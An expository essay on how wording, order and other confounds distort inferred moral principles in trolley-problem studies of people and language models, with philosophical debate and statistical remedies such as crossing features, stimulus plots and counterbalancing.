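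The principle a researcher found would depend on the prompt. GPT-4o-mini's answers to the described scenarios fit a rule against using people as a means, while its answers about permissibility fit "save the greater number" almost perfectly. The result could also change if the test were repeated on another day. GPT-4o's approval of pulling the lever fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, with the same prompt and model version.

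### Inaction or the word "no"?

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning that they more often endorsed doing nothing. A second study, with 490 participants, replicated this result and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not show. Rephrasing the question could therefore change these models' decisions even when the physical action stayed the same.

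Researchers can distinguish omission bias from a preference for one outcome by reversing what happens if the agent does nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly injured deer. In one version, a friend will put the deer down only if you say so. In the other, the friend will do it unless you stop him. To end the deer's suffering, you would act in the first version and do nothing in the second. If a model does nothing in both, its choices don't consistently favor either outcome for the deer.

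Lee and colleagues tested eight models on 218 pairs like this. Gemma-3-12B chose inaction in both versions of 55.0% of the pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 6.3% and chose to act in both versions of 22.7%. These rates come from an unusually difficult set, because Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated philosophers, such as a utilitarian and a Kantian, consistently preferred opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30% on the selected scenarios and about 12% on a sample of the rejected ones.

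The wording of the questions is also a confound. The question is whether you will have your friend put the deer down in the first version and whether you will stop him in the second, so "no" means inaction in both. A model biased toward the word "no" will appear to have an omission bias. Asking "Will you let your friend continue?" in the second version would help separate these biases, because "yes" would then mean inaction.

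Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates several causes of a preference for "yes" or "no". A model may favor the word itself, the answer printed in a particular position, or affirming whatever the question proposes. Huang put 20 dilemmas to ten recent models, asking whether they approved or opposed an action and varying which answer came first. In another version, the letters A and B replaced "yes" and "no", so that affirming no longer required a particular word. The experiment took 1.35 million requests.

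Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" was printed first, on a scale where −1 is the strongest possible pull towards "no". Huang attributes −0.70 of this to a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 to a preference for whichever answer came last. When "no" is printed first, the two preferences oppose each other, and the bias is −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49. Averaging over both orders would remove the effect of position but leave the −0.70 bias towards the word "no".

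GPT-5.6-Luna, with its reasoning turned off, had almost no bias in the yes-no format (−0.08). But when the answers were A and B, it had a bias of +0.42 towards affirming the question, so it tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. A bias against the word "yes" may have canceled this tendency in the yes-no format, or the letters may have strengthened it. If tested only with "yes" and "no", this model would have seemed one of the least biased.

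All ten models gave much steadier results when asked for ratings on a numerical scale, so their judgments seem more stable than their yes-no answers suggest.

### Labels, loaded descriptions and pictures

Layout can affect models' answers even when they aren't choosing between "yes" and "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' responses. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld because the way researchers had presented the options confounded them.

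Averaging over layouts can hide their effect on a model's judgments. Wasson and colleagues found that reversing two options usually changed a model's ranking of moral principles. They also averaged each model's choices over both orders and six sets of vignettes. After averaging, four of the five models had neat, very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation. For three of these models, the averaged ranking didn't match any ranking from a single set and order. Wasson and colleagues call the averaged structure an artifact. But an exact match is a demanding test, since seven principles have 5,040 possible rankings, and averaging can also reveal a weak but real tendency. Even so, the averaged ranking can't predict how a model will judge a particular set.

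In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote dilemmas to emphasize values that favored the option a model had originally rejected. In moral dilemmas, these rewrites changed 33% to 43% of three small models' decisions, compared with 12% to 14% for ordinary paraphrases. Describing an option more vividly changed barely more moral decisions than paraphrasing did.

Hwang and colleagues say that their rewrites preserve the facts, and their quality check with a language model mostly supported this. But one of their examples makes it doubtful, because it changes a post with "harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". A contested idea needn't be harmful, so a model that is less likely to censor the second post may be responding to a real difference.

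Pictures can weaken the influence of morally important features on a model's choices. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same dilemmas as text and as game-like images that included the text. With text alone, LLaMA-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 when acting meant sacrificing ten people to save one, to 0.6 when it meant sacrificing one to save ten. With images, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. A preference model fitted to the answers from images would give the number of lives little weight.

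### Moral content or the word "morally"?

These studies all infer what a model responds to from its answers. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined the internal components of 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. A prompt like "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A component that affects the answer could be responding to any of the three.

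To separate them, the researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only a few words. One moral pair contrasts comforting a crying child with mocking one. Other normative pairs involve prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as greeting the host of a party or avoiding the host. Descriptive pairs cover things that are simply good or bad, such as a harvest after steady rain or after a drought. Five people rated the pairs without knowing their intended categories, and 227 pairs passed: 80 moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. The researchers gave each model every phrase with and without "morally" at the end of the prompt.

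Liga and colleagues first looked at attention heads, components that pass information from earlier words to later ones. They ran a model on the worse phrase of a pair, replaced one head's output with its output for the better phrase, and measured how far the answer moved. They had already used an older set of moral pairs to choose the ten heads in each model that seemed most specific to morality. On the new pairs, these heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect in moral judgments as in other normative judgments. The ratio of the moral share to the other was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. A ratio well above 1 would have indicated that the heads were specialized for morality.

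Disabling the heads removed about 23% of the models' preference for the better moral phrase when the word "morally" was present and 18% when it was absent, so their effect didn't depend only on that word. In a sample from ETHICS, disabling them also removed 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The models seem to use the same heads to judge cruelty, bad manners and poor reasoning.

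The results were very different for features found with sparse autoencoders, the technique that Movva and colleagues used to describe differences between chat replies. Liga and colleagues had selected features that distinguished moral prompts from neutral ones. But the moral prompts ended in "is morally" and the neutral ones ended in phrases such as "is typically", so the ending varied with the content. On the new pairs, where the ending was the same for every category, descriptive phrases activated these features 70% to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. A sentence about the harvest that ended in "is morally" activated them almost fully. Without the word "morally", even moral phrases barely activated them.

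A researcher who saw only the original comparison could easily have called these "moral features", making the same mistake as attributing a pronoun's effect to harm as a means. However, the autoencoders captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so they may have missed features that do respond to moral content.

The models do distinguish moral matters from other kinds. In 81% to 92% of cases, when a prompt ended in "is a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the standard that the human raters had chosen. Liga and colleagues removed the internal signal for moral words from eight of the smaller models. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2% to 11% and had less effect on other judgments.

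The word "morally" also influenced the models' answers. Without it, the models separated better phrases from worse ones about equally well in all three categories, with typical gaps of 0.71 for moral pairs, 0.68 for other normative pairs and 0.64 for descriptive pairs. Adding it widened the gap for moral pairs to 1.00 and narrowed the gap for descriptive pairs to 0.37. If a dataset used "morally" only in its questions about harm, a learner could overestimate how much more strongly the models respond to harm than to bad manners.

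These results come from short phrases that the models completed with words such as "good" or "wrong". When the models chose between two options labeled A and B, disabling the ten heads had a larger effect than disabling any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. The same heads may therefore not matter in forced choices like those in the Moral Machine.

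## When a feature is an artifact and when it is a reason

Researchers who call a feature a confound have assumed that it isn't a moral reason. Hardly anyone will object when the feature is a pronoun or the label "Case 1". The assumption is much more controversial when the feature is whether someone acts or lets something happen, or whether a man is pushed or dropped through a trapdoor. Even the choice between the words "kill" and "save" is less clearly an artifact than it seems.

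### Acting and letting happen

Foot explained the tram case by distinguishing killing from letting die. The driver will kill either five people or one, so he should kill one. A surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient for his organs kills one person rather than let five die, and Foot thought the duty not to kill takes priority over the duty to help. If Foot was right, a preference for doing nothing is often a sound moral judgment. Studies of language models call a similar preference "omission bias", which assumes the distinction has no moral weight.

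Philosophers disagree even about the plain switch case. *Who Turned the Trolley?* (Kamm, 2013) discusses why Thomson changed her mind about it in 2008. She imagined a bystander who can turn the trolley onto one workman, turn it onto himself, or do nothing. She argued that he may not sacrifice the workman to save the five if he could sacrifice himself instead, and that morality doesn't require him to give up his life. If he is unwilling to do so, he should therefore let the five die. Thomson concluded that the ordinary bystander, who can't sacrifice himself, may not turn the trolley either. A researcher who dismissed all reluctance to throw the switch as an artifact would be dismissing the considered view of Thomson, who introduced the case.

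Kamm thinks turning the trolley is sometimes permissible even when the alternative is only to let people die. In one of her cases, the driver is thrown clear of the trolley and lands next to a switch. Kamm believes he may use it, although by then he would only be letting the five die if he did nothing.

Kamm still takes the distinction between harming and not aiding very seriously. In Voorhoeve's interview *Frances Kamm* (2009), she discusses philosophers who say that keeping $1,000 that could save a life is as bad as killing, but who keep the money and blame their own weakness. She points out that nobody would offer that excuse for killing someone for $1,000. This is good evidence that people believe in the distinction, including some who officially deny it, but weaker evidence that they are right to believe in it.

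Even a researcher who accepts the distinction between killing and letting die has to check whether a vignette set tests it. Thomson described a motorist whose brakes fail with five people ahead. If he takes his hands off the wheel and runs them over, he kills them rather than merely letting them die. The same may be true of a driverless car that stays on course. The Moral Machine's small effect for inaction therefore doesn't show that players reject the distinction, because they may have thought that the car would kill someone either way.

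### The case against personal force

*Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) describes 2009 experiments in which Greene, Cushman and others separated personal force, meaning force from the agent's own muscles, from physical contact and distance. Each participant judged one of four versions of the footbridge case. *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (Greene, 2010), a work in progress, gives the approval rates.

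| How the agent makes the man fall | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch far away | 63% |

Using force made a significant difference, but touching the man or standing near him did not. Greene and his co-authors concluded that the effect Cushman and colleagues had earlier attributed to contact was due to force.

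Greene argues from this result that people's verdicts on trolley cases are at least somewhat unreliable, because force strongly influences them and is morally irrelevant in such cases. He compares this with research showing that a defendant's race influences juries in capital cases. Concluding that the juries are unfair requires the further premise that race ought not to matter. He relies on near-universal agreement for the claim that force is irrelevant. If a friend phoned from the tracks for moral advice, you probably wouldn't say that it depends on whether they would have to push the man or could use a switch.

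*Ethics and Intuitions* (Singer, 2005) draws on Greene's research to argue that we should push the man off the footbridge to save five others. For most of human evolution, people could only attack each other at close range, so we evolved strong emotional reactions to that kind of violence. Switches that divert trains are too recent to have had such an effect. Singer sees no moral importance in whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. He thinks the judgment that five deaths are worse than one is different, because it has a rational basis and doesn't seem to come from our evolutionary past.

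Part of Singer's evidence was the slow approvals in Greene's original battery. He took them as a sign that people had reasoned past an emotional reaction, but the pattern turned out to be an artifact.

Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, objects that evolution presumably also shaped the intuition that we should save more lives, so evolutionary origins give us no reason to trust one intuition over the other. He adds that the argument he is criticizing would be just as plausible without any claims about emotion or the brain. Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, responds similarly to Greene's argument that an evolved aversion to incest doesn't justify condemning all incest. Lott says the aversion's origin doesn't weaken any good reason we find for the condemnation, and if we find none, we should already doubt the condemnation.

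These objections seem right, but the comparison with juries still largely holds. Lott accepts that experiments can reveal what influences a judgment and that we can then ask whether it should. The experiment and the claim that personal force is irrelevant together show that something has gone wrong, but not which verdicts are mistaken.

### Force and using a person as a means

Perhaps force matters only because it accompanies something morally relevant. Berker suspects that the difference between the footbridge and switch cases may no longer seem irrelevant once we know exactly what it is. An obvious candidate is that pushing the man uses him as a means.

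This can't explain the differences in the table, because the man's body stops the trolley in all four versions. Greene also asked participants how likely the plan was to turn out as described, better or worse, and adjusted the main ratings for their answers. He is confident, perhaps too confident, that any remaining difference between the pole and the trapdoor isn't morally relevant. Berker suggests that people may imagine the man fighting back and endangering the person who pushes him, which is harder to do against a trapdoor. Adjusting for worse expected outcomes probably accounted for some of this worry, but not necessarily all of it.

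Force and harm as a means are easy to confuse across a wider range of cases. Greene and his co-authors reclassified 19 dilemmas that people had rated for permissibility on a seven-point scale in a study by Cushman and colleagues.

| | Harm as a side effect | Harm as a means |
|---|---|---|
| No personal force | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Personal force | 4.53 | 2.92 |

Comparing only the cases that resemble the switch (rated 4.25) with those that resemble the footbridge (2.92) gives a gap of 1.33 points, but doesn't separate the effect of using the victim as a means from the effect of adding force. Cases that used the victim without force were rated 3.58, which suggests that each factor accounts for about half of the gap. This split is rough because each group contains only three to six dilemmas. Force didn't lower the ratings when the harm was a side effect.

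That last result fits a case of Kamm's that Berker uses against Greene's older definition of a personal dilemma. Five people are sitting on a huge turntable in the trolley's path. Pushing the turntable swings them to safety but slams it into a bystander, who dies. Kamm thinks the push is permissible, so force alone doesn't seem to make an act wrong.

One explanation for the interaction is that pushing someone makes it harder to ignore that you are using him. The people who approved of the trapdoor would then be mistaken, because they overlooked a good reason against killing the man. Greene concludes instead that the reaction against pushing is the mistake. The approval rates fit both interpretations. Greene's case depends on his dual-process theory and on a principle, which Lott discusses, that we should rely less on automatic emotional responses when a problem is unfamiliar. Someone who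 rejects that principle can accept all the experimental results and still think that pushing the man is wrong.

Research on harm as a means has also had confounds. Earlier studies compared Thomson's loop case, where a man's body stops the trolley, with a version in which a heavy weight behind him stops it. People judged the action more harshly in the first version, apparently because it used the man as a means. But the first version also described the man as a "heavy object", a phrase the second used only for the weight. Greene and his co-authors found no significant difference between the two cases in their own experiment and attributed the earlier result to the wording. The fact that an action uses someone as a means may be a good moral reason to judge it more harshly, but part of the measured effect can still be an artifact.

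### Kamm's defense of judgments about cases

Kamm agrees that pushing isn't what makes it wrong to kill the man in the footbridge case. In one of her variants, the driver can stop the trolley only by pressing a button that topples the man off the bridge. She thinks this is still impermissible, even though the driver would otherwise kill five people himself. Her objection to killing the man therefore doesn't depend on force, so showing that force is morally irrelevant wouldn't undermine it.

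She also tells Voorhoeve that judgments about cases can be wrong and need reasons beyond our emotional responses. But she thinks that we don't fully understand a principle until we have tried it on many cases, and that varying the details protects us from generalizing too quickly. For example, she thinks that turning the trolley is permissible in the loop case, although the five survive only because it hits the man. She explains this by distinguishing between acting *because* someone will be hit and acting *in order to* hit him, rather than by concluding that we may use people. The person who turns the trolley wants to remove the threat now facing the five, and does so knowing that the man's body will stop the trolley from coming round again.

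A critic may see this as inventing distinctions to protect verdicts. Singer complains that philosophers keep proposing principles to justify their intuitions about trolleys, and others keep finding counterexamples. Kamm can reply that a principle that survives many varied cases is better supported than one that fits two. But Norcross, in *Off Her Trolley?*, quotes her advice to consult your own judgments about cases rather than a survey, and those judgments can conflict with survey results. About 60% of participants approved of the trapdoor, while Kamm thinks that even toppling the man by machine is wrong. Her approach avoids the influence of force on other people's verdicts, but it relies heavily on one person's judgments, and philosophers aren't immune to order effects.

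Kamm's defense is persuasive against the claim that all intuitions about the footbridge are reactions to pushing. It doesn't help someone who approves of dropping the man through a trapdoor but not of pushing him. That person needs a reason why force matters, and neither Kamm nor Singer offers one.

### What a choice of words tells the reader

Sher and McKenzie argued in 2006 that it can be rational to respond even to frames, which seem easier to dismiss. In the disease problem, saving 200 of the 600 people means that 400 die, so the two descriptions are logically equivalent. But a speaker's choice between equivalent descriptions can still carry information. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be full, for example, so a listener who hears those words can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from it.

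Readers may make similar guesses about vignettes. A doctor who says that a treatment saves 200 people may be recommending it, and one who says that 400 will die may be warning against it. Someone who reads that throwing the switch will "kill" one person may infer that the writer considers the act a killing that needs a strong justification. These inferences are often sensible in ordinary conversation.

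In a framing experiment, the researcher assigns the wording at random, so it carries no information about the case. Readers who don't know this can reasonably infer something about the case from the wording and be misled. Demaree-Cotton's estimate that framing changes about a fifth of verdicts doesn't separate these inferences from careless thinking, so it can't be used to measure how often people are irrational.

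For someone inducing principles, the effect of the wording is still an artifact. Information about what the speaker thinks can be evidence that an act is right, but it doesn't make it right. If "save" suggests that the plan is more likely to work, the principle should mention the relevant reason, which is the chance of success, instead of the verb.

### Describing judgments and guiding conduct

Whether personal force belongs in a principle depends on what the principle is for. Singer separates why we think as we do about morality from what we ought to do. Greene similarly divides the trolley problem into the descriptive question of what makes people approve or disapprove and the normative question of when they should.

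A descriptive principle should include everything that influences people's judgments. If force lowers approval only when the victim is used as a means, the principle should include that condition. It should also include the effect of the word "kill" if people approve less often after reading it. Leaving out such influences because they are embarrassing would make the principle's predictions worse and make people look more principled than they are.

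A principle meant to guide conduct should include only features that still seem to matter after reflection. A well-known account of reflection is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgments about cases until they fit together. Peter Singer thinks this method gives too much authority to existing intuitions, unless we interpret it so broadly that we could reject all of them. But any version would at least require people to consider whether they can defend relying on the features that influenced their judgments.

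Suppose a learner fits this rule to the four versions of the footbridge case: "Killing the man to save five is wrong if you push him and acceptable if you drop him through a trapdoor." The rule matches the majority verdict in all four versions. If equal numbers of people judge each version, it also matches 64.5% of individual answers, the most that any rule with one fixed answer per version could match. It describes these answers clearly better than "never kill someone as a means," which would match 53.5%, or "save the greater number," which would match 46.5%.

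Suppose a railway company adopts a rule that forbids staff to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley but allows them to drop him through a trapdoor. If the company then installs a trapdoor on the bridge, an attendant may kill a man he was previously forbidden to kill. The man still has not consented, the same five people are in danger, and his body is still what stops the trolley. Kamm would forbid the killing in both cases and Singer would permit it in both, so each would reject the rule.

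Deleting force from the rule wouldn't automatically produce a better guide, because someone would still have to decide whether to forbid the trapdoor or permit the push. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would make the 59% and 31% estimates more precise, but it wouldn't settle that choice. Asking a different question might help, as Bigman and Gray learned more by offering equal treatment as an answer. A researcher could show people both versions of the footbridge case, point out that only the method of killing differs, and ask whether they would defend treating the two cases differently. Their answers would be verdicts on whether force is a reason, though wording and order could still influence them.

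## Finding and removing confounds

Even after we decide that a feature isn't a moral reason, we still don't know whether it influenced a particular principle. Some checks for this require only the vignettes, while others require verdicts, new texts or new participants. The set of 100 vignettes is a useful test case because it has a known confound. Of its 50 cases of harm as a means, 48 address the reader as "you", compared with 2 of the other 50.

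### Which features go together

The easiest check is a table of associations between features. A researcher codes each vignette for every feature they can think of, such as whether the death is a means, the grammatical person, the verb, the word count and whether the agent's own life is at stake. They then calculate how strongly each pair of features is associated. This requires no verdicts, so they can do it while the vignettes are still easy to change.

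The phi coefficient is a common measure of association between two yes-or-no features, and it runs from −1 to 1. If each feature is present in half of the vignettes, phi is the share of vignettes where the two match (both present or both absent) minus the share where they don't. In the set of 100, harm as a means and the second person match in 96 vignettes, so phi is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92.

Twenty features make 190 pairs, and in a set of 100 vignettes about nine of those pairs will have a phi beyond ±0.2 by chance. A chance correlation is still worth fixing when it involves the feature under study, because it can mislead a learner as much as one caused by a bad writing habit.

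The table doesn't show confounds that involve three features. Suppose a set evenly crosses harm type (means or side effect) with grammatical person (second or third), and uses "kill" in second-person means cases and third-person side-effect cases, and "save" in the rest. The verb then has a phi of zero with both harm type and person. But if "kill" makes people judge more harshly, using someone as a means will seem worse when "you" do it than when John does. A learner could report this effect of wording as a moral principle.

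The table is also only as reliable as the coding. A program can count pronouns, but a person has to judge whether a death serves as a means, preferably someone other than the vignette's writer. Liga and colleagues had five raters judge pairs of phrases without knowing the intended category. They kept a pair only if at least four raters chose the intended better phrase and recognized the intended type of standard, and if the raters gave the pair a suitable moral score. Nine of the 89 pairs intended as moral didn't meet these criteria.

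### Why four cases aren't enough

The means rule and the second-person rule give different verdicts on only four of the 100 vignettes. After collecting the verdicts, a researcher can count how many of these four majority verdicts match each rule and apply a sign test. The test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided if each majority verdict were equally likely to match either rule.

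With four such vignettes, even a 4 to 0 split gives *p* = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so no result could reach the usual 0.05 threshold. With ten, a 9 to 1 split gives *p* = 22/1,024 = 0.021, but an 8 to 2 split gives 0.109.

If the means rule is correct and each vignette has a 90% chance of favoring it, ten vignettes will produce a split of 9 to 1 or better about 74% of the time. With twelve vignettes, a split of 10 to 2 is enough, and the chance of doing at least that well is 89%. Changing the pronoun in eight vignettes would have provided the twelve and taken an afternoon at most.

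The test's sample size has to be the number of vignettes, not the number of answers. A thousand people judging the four vignettes would give 4,000 answers, but the sample size would still be four.

### What the surface alone predicts

A surface-only baseline is a predictor that uses the pronoun, the length, the verb and similar features, but no information about who dies or why. The researcher trains it on some vignettes and measures how many verdicts it predicts correctly on others. One well-known reason for checking this, mentioned in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), is that earlier research found models relying on the second sentence alone in tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

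A high score doesn't show that the surface features influenced anyone. Here are the expected scores on the 100 vignettes for the two imaginary populations, one that reacts only to harm as a means and one that reacts only to grammatical person.

| What the predictor sees | People react to harm as a means | People react to the pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun only | 86.8% | 93.5% |
| Harm as a means only | 90.0% | 90.0% |
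| Both | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The pronoun predicts well in both columns. The gain from adding harm as a means to a predictor that already includes the pronoun is more informative. It is 3.2 points in one population and zero in the other. But that difference comes from the same four vignettes, so the baseline is enough to detect a problem but not to resolve it.

A low score rules out confounds only in the surface features that the researcher gave the predictor. If those features don't include the verb, the score can't reveal a confound with "kill".

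### Refitting by position

To check for order effects, researchers need to know the order in which each participant saw the vignettes. They can then fit the same principle separately to early and late verdicts, or to verdicts that follow different types of case. If a weight changes a lot between these fits, it is partly a product of order.

The most useful subset is the participants' first verdicts, which no earlier case can have influenced. If 500 people judge the 100 vignettes in separate random orders, each vignette will get about five first verdicts. That is too few to say much about any one vignette, but enough to estimate the 80-point gap between means cases and the rest to within about 5 points, ignoring differences between the stories. If the gap were only 60 points later in the session, the change would show up in this comparison.

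However, if everyone saw the vignettes in the same order, refitting can't separate position from content. It can also miss effects that cancel out, as might happen in the Moral Machine, where a random mix of crashes comes before each position.

With language models, the format of the prompt needs the same treatment. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* compared three formats that differed only in where they placed the instructions or the explanation. For 35.2% of the pairings of a model with an unaltered post, the three formats did not all produce the same verdict. Some of this disagreement is the models' ordinary inconsistency, but a principle that fits the verdicts from only one of these formats is hard to attribute to the model's moral views.

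### Leaving out vignettes, templates and whole sets

Holding back answers at random is a weak test, since most vignettes then appear in both the training data and the test data. A learner could memorize the majority verdict on each of the 100 vignettes and match 90% of the held-back answers without learning any principle. The researcher should hold back all the answers to a vignette together.

Many vignettes are also versions of one another, like the personal and impersonal versions of each scenario in the battery that Christensen and colleagues rebuilt. Training on one version gives a learner a good deal of information about the other, so both belong on the same side of the train-test split.

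The hardest test uses a set written by a different author. If that set is evenly crossed, the second-person rule will do no better than chance on it. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* similarly argues that replications should use new but comparable stimuli as well as new people, since the original result might depend on quirks of the original stimuli.

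Few researchers seem to compare their instruments in this way. *To kill or not to kill* (Ni, Burns et al., 2023) reviewed 20 studies that developed or validated measures of life-and-death moral decisions, 17 of which used dilemmas, and found little evidence about how the measures relate to one another. Testing on another set also fails if both sets share a confound, which is a real risk when authors keep revising each other's trolley cases.

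Researchers also need separate vignettes for choosing a principle and for testing it. If a researcher tries 50 useless principles on 20 vignettes with evenly balanced verdicts, the best one will match about 15 verdicts by chance. Liga and colleagues found the same problem inside language models, where components looked more specific to morality on the pairs used to select them than on new pairs. Clifford and colleagues avoid this problem by filtering principles on part of the training data and scoring them on a separate test set.

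### Vignettes as a random sample

Psychologists routinely treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but often analyze the results as if their vignettes were the only ones that could exist. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, show that this can seriously bias the conclusions. They recommend a mixed model, which treats both the participants and the stimuli as random samples:

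verdict = overall average + effect of harm as a means + participant's leaning + vignette's oddity + noise

Suppose that stories with the same moral features differ in approval by a standard deviation of 15 percentage points because of their plots. A researcher writes one means case and one side-effect case and gives each to 5,000 people. If the analysis includes only the variation among people, the standard error of the difference in approval is about 1 point, so a 10-point difference looks like overwhelming evidence of an effect. If it also includes the variation among stories, the standard error is about 21 points, and a difference of at least 10 points would occur nearly two-thirds of the time even if harm as a means had no effect. Adding participants wouldn't help, but using 25 stories of each type would reduce the standard error to about 4 points.

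Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, emphasize that using too few stimuli makes it unclear what an experiment measured, as well as making it harder to generalize to other cases. When a single story represents a category, any apparent effect of the category could equally be an effect of that story.

But a mixed model treats each story's oddities as random, so it doesn't protect against a confound that runs through the whole set. If people reacted only to the pronoun, the model would still estimate the effect of harm as a means at 80 points, with a standard error of only about 3.4.

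*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) criticizes this approach for concentrating on the average effect. It recommends plotting the result for each stimulus next to the variation expected from chance alone. One example is a study with 20 pairs of vignettes about when it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret transgression. The average ratings for intentional and unintentional transgressions differed by 0.65 points, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant effect on their own, and nearly half showed no real sign of one.

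The largest effect came from a pair in which John cuts himself, either on purpose because of emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that people wanted John to get help rather than punishment. In the pair at the other end of the plot, Kathy surprises her husband with opera tickets, which is not really a transgression. Simonsohn calls these explanations speculation, but they are easy to test, and nobody would have thought of them by looking only at the average.

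An average effect of zero can be just as misleading. In a study of how people choose partners for a task, participants chose Black candidates about equally often in expansive (22%) and constrictive (23%) poses. But pose had a significant effect for about half of the individual candidates. One man was chosen 47% of the time in a constrictive pose and 13% of the time in an expansive one.

Simonsohn also disputes the need for dozens or hundreds of stimuli, and thinks five to ten well-chosen ones are often more than enough. He is probably right if the goal is to find out why an effect occurs. But someone who wants a principle that covers new cases also needs to know how much the effect varies from story to story, and ten stories are too few to estimate that very precisely.

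A stimulus plot works well on the 100 vignettes. If people react only to the pronoun, 48 of the means cases will have about 93.5% "wrong" verdicts and the other two about 6.5%. Anyone who reads those two has a good chance of noticing that both are about "John".

### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to change only one feature of a vignette and give the versions to comparable groups. If people react to harm as a means, replacing "you" with "John" throughout the 100 vignettes would not change the verdicts. If they react to the pronoun, "wrong" verdicts on the rewritten cases would fall from 93.5% to 6.5%. Smaller effects require larger samples, and an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 55% takes about 1,600 answers per version.

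Language models can do the rewriting quickly, but someone has to check the results. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash write nearly 30,000 altered posts, and two people audited 100 of them. Both judged that all 100 preserved the central conflict, and 94 passed every check. The other six had minor faults, such as a shift in tone or an awkwardly placed sentence. This is a good result, but even when all 100 sampled posts preserve the conflict, up to about 3% of the full set, or some 900 posts, could fail to.

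The rewriter can also introduce a confound. If people wrote the original vignettes and a language model wrote all the altered ones, the two groups differ in style as well as in the target feature. A second rewrite of the originals that keeps the target feature unchanged would show how much the style matters. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left Gemini out of the models that judged the posts, since a model may favor its own writing.

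Confounds are easier to control in short phrases. Liga and colleagues gave both versions of each pair the same number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) and used the same sentence templates for moral and other normative pairs. Full vignettes can rarely be matched this closely. For example, replacing a push with a switch also changes how likely the plan seems to work, and a rewrite can't test a feature in isolation if readers infer other changes from it.

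### Crossing features and balancing order

If the checks find a confound, the best remedy is usually to write the missing cases. Once every combination of harm as a means and grammatical person is equally common, the two rules disagree on 50 vignettes instead of four.

Liga and colleagues had found supposed moral features in language models. When they gave every type of phrase the same ending, they saw that these features responded mostly to the word "morally" or "ethically" at the end of the prompt, and much less to what the phrase was about.

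Each new yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations to cover, so six features make 64. With only one vignette for each, every combination depends on a single story. Software can help researchers keep track of the combinations. SweetPea, a programming language that Musslick and colleagues (2021) describe, lets researchers state their factors and constraints and then samples unbiased sequences of trials.

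Software can't make every combination believable, though. A passenger, unlike a pedestrian, can't cross on red, and a story in which someone pushes a man without touching him needs a contrived mechanism. Christensen and colleagues dropped both versions of a cliffhanger dilemma because the plot required unlikely acrobatics. A crossed set that includes such cases may replace one confound with another, since readers doubt some combinations more than others.

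Picking a balanced subset of the 100 existing vignettes would save work but yield only eight, two of each type. In *Stimulus Selection As a Researcher Degree of Freedom*, Strand, Liben-Nowell and colleagues (2018) examine a related practice in research on spoken words. They show that selecting "low" and "high" groups matched on confounding features, then comparing the groups, can lead to wrong conclusions. Moral vignettes may have the same problem, since a third-person means case in a set where nearly all the others use "you" may be unusual in other ways too.

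Counterbalancing removes confounds due to order, as crossing removes those due to content. Four vignettes have 24 possible orders, but the four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are enough to put each vignette in each position once and directly after each of the others once. If A is the footbridge case, each of the other three follows it, immediately or later, in two of the four orders. Even if its effect on judgments lasts beyond the next vignette, it therefore falls on the other three equally.

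Counterbalancing sometimes removes only part of a confound. Averaging over both orders of "yes" and "no" would leave most of the bias that Huang measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it comes from the word "no" itself. Counterbalancing also spreads carry-over evenly but doesn't remove it. Removing it would require asking each person for only one verdict, so collecting 50 verdicts on each of 100 vignettes would take 5,000 people instead of 50.

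### Several wordings for each case

A researcher can also write several versions of each vignette and assign them at random. If approval of a case varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points, averaging over four independent wordings reduces that standard deviation to 4 points. Each participant still reads one version of each vignette, so the extra work is mostly writing and checking the versions.

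Paraphrases of a vignette have to vary the confounded feature. If four paraphrases of a second-person vignette all say "you", the pronoun is still confounded with harm as a means. A similar problem arises if one person writes all the versions and always uses "kill" to describe a shove. Using several writers who don't know which principle is under test should help, as should checking the new versions in the table of associations.

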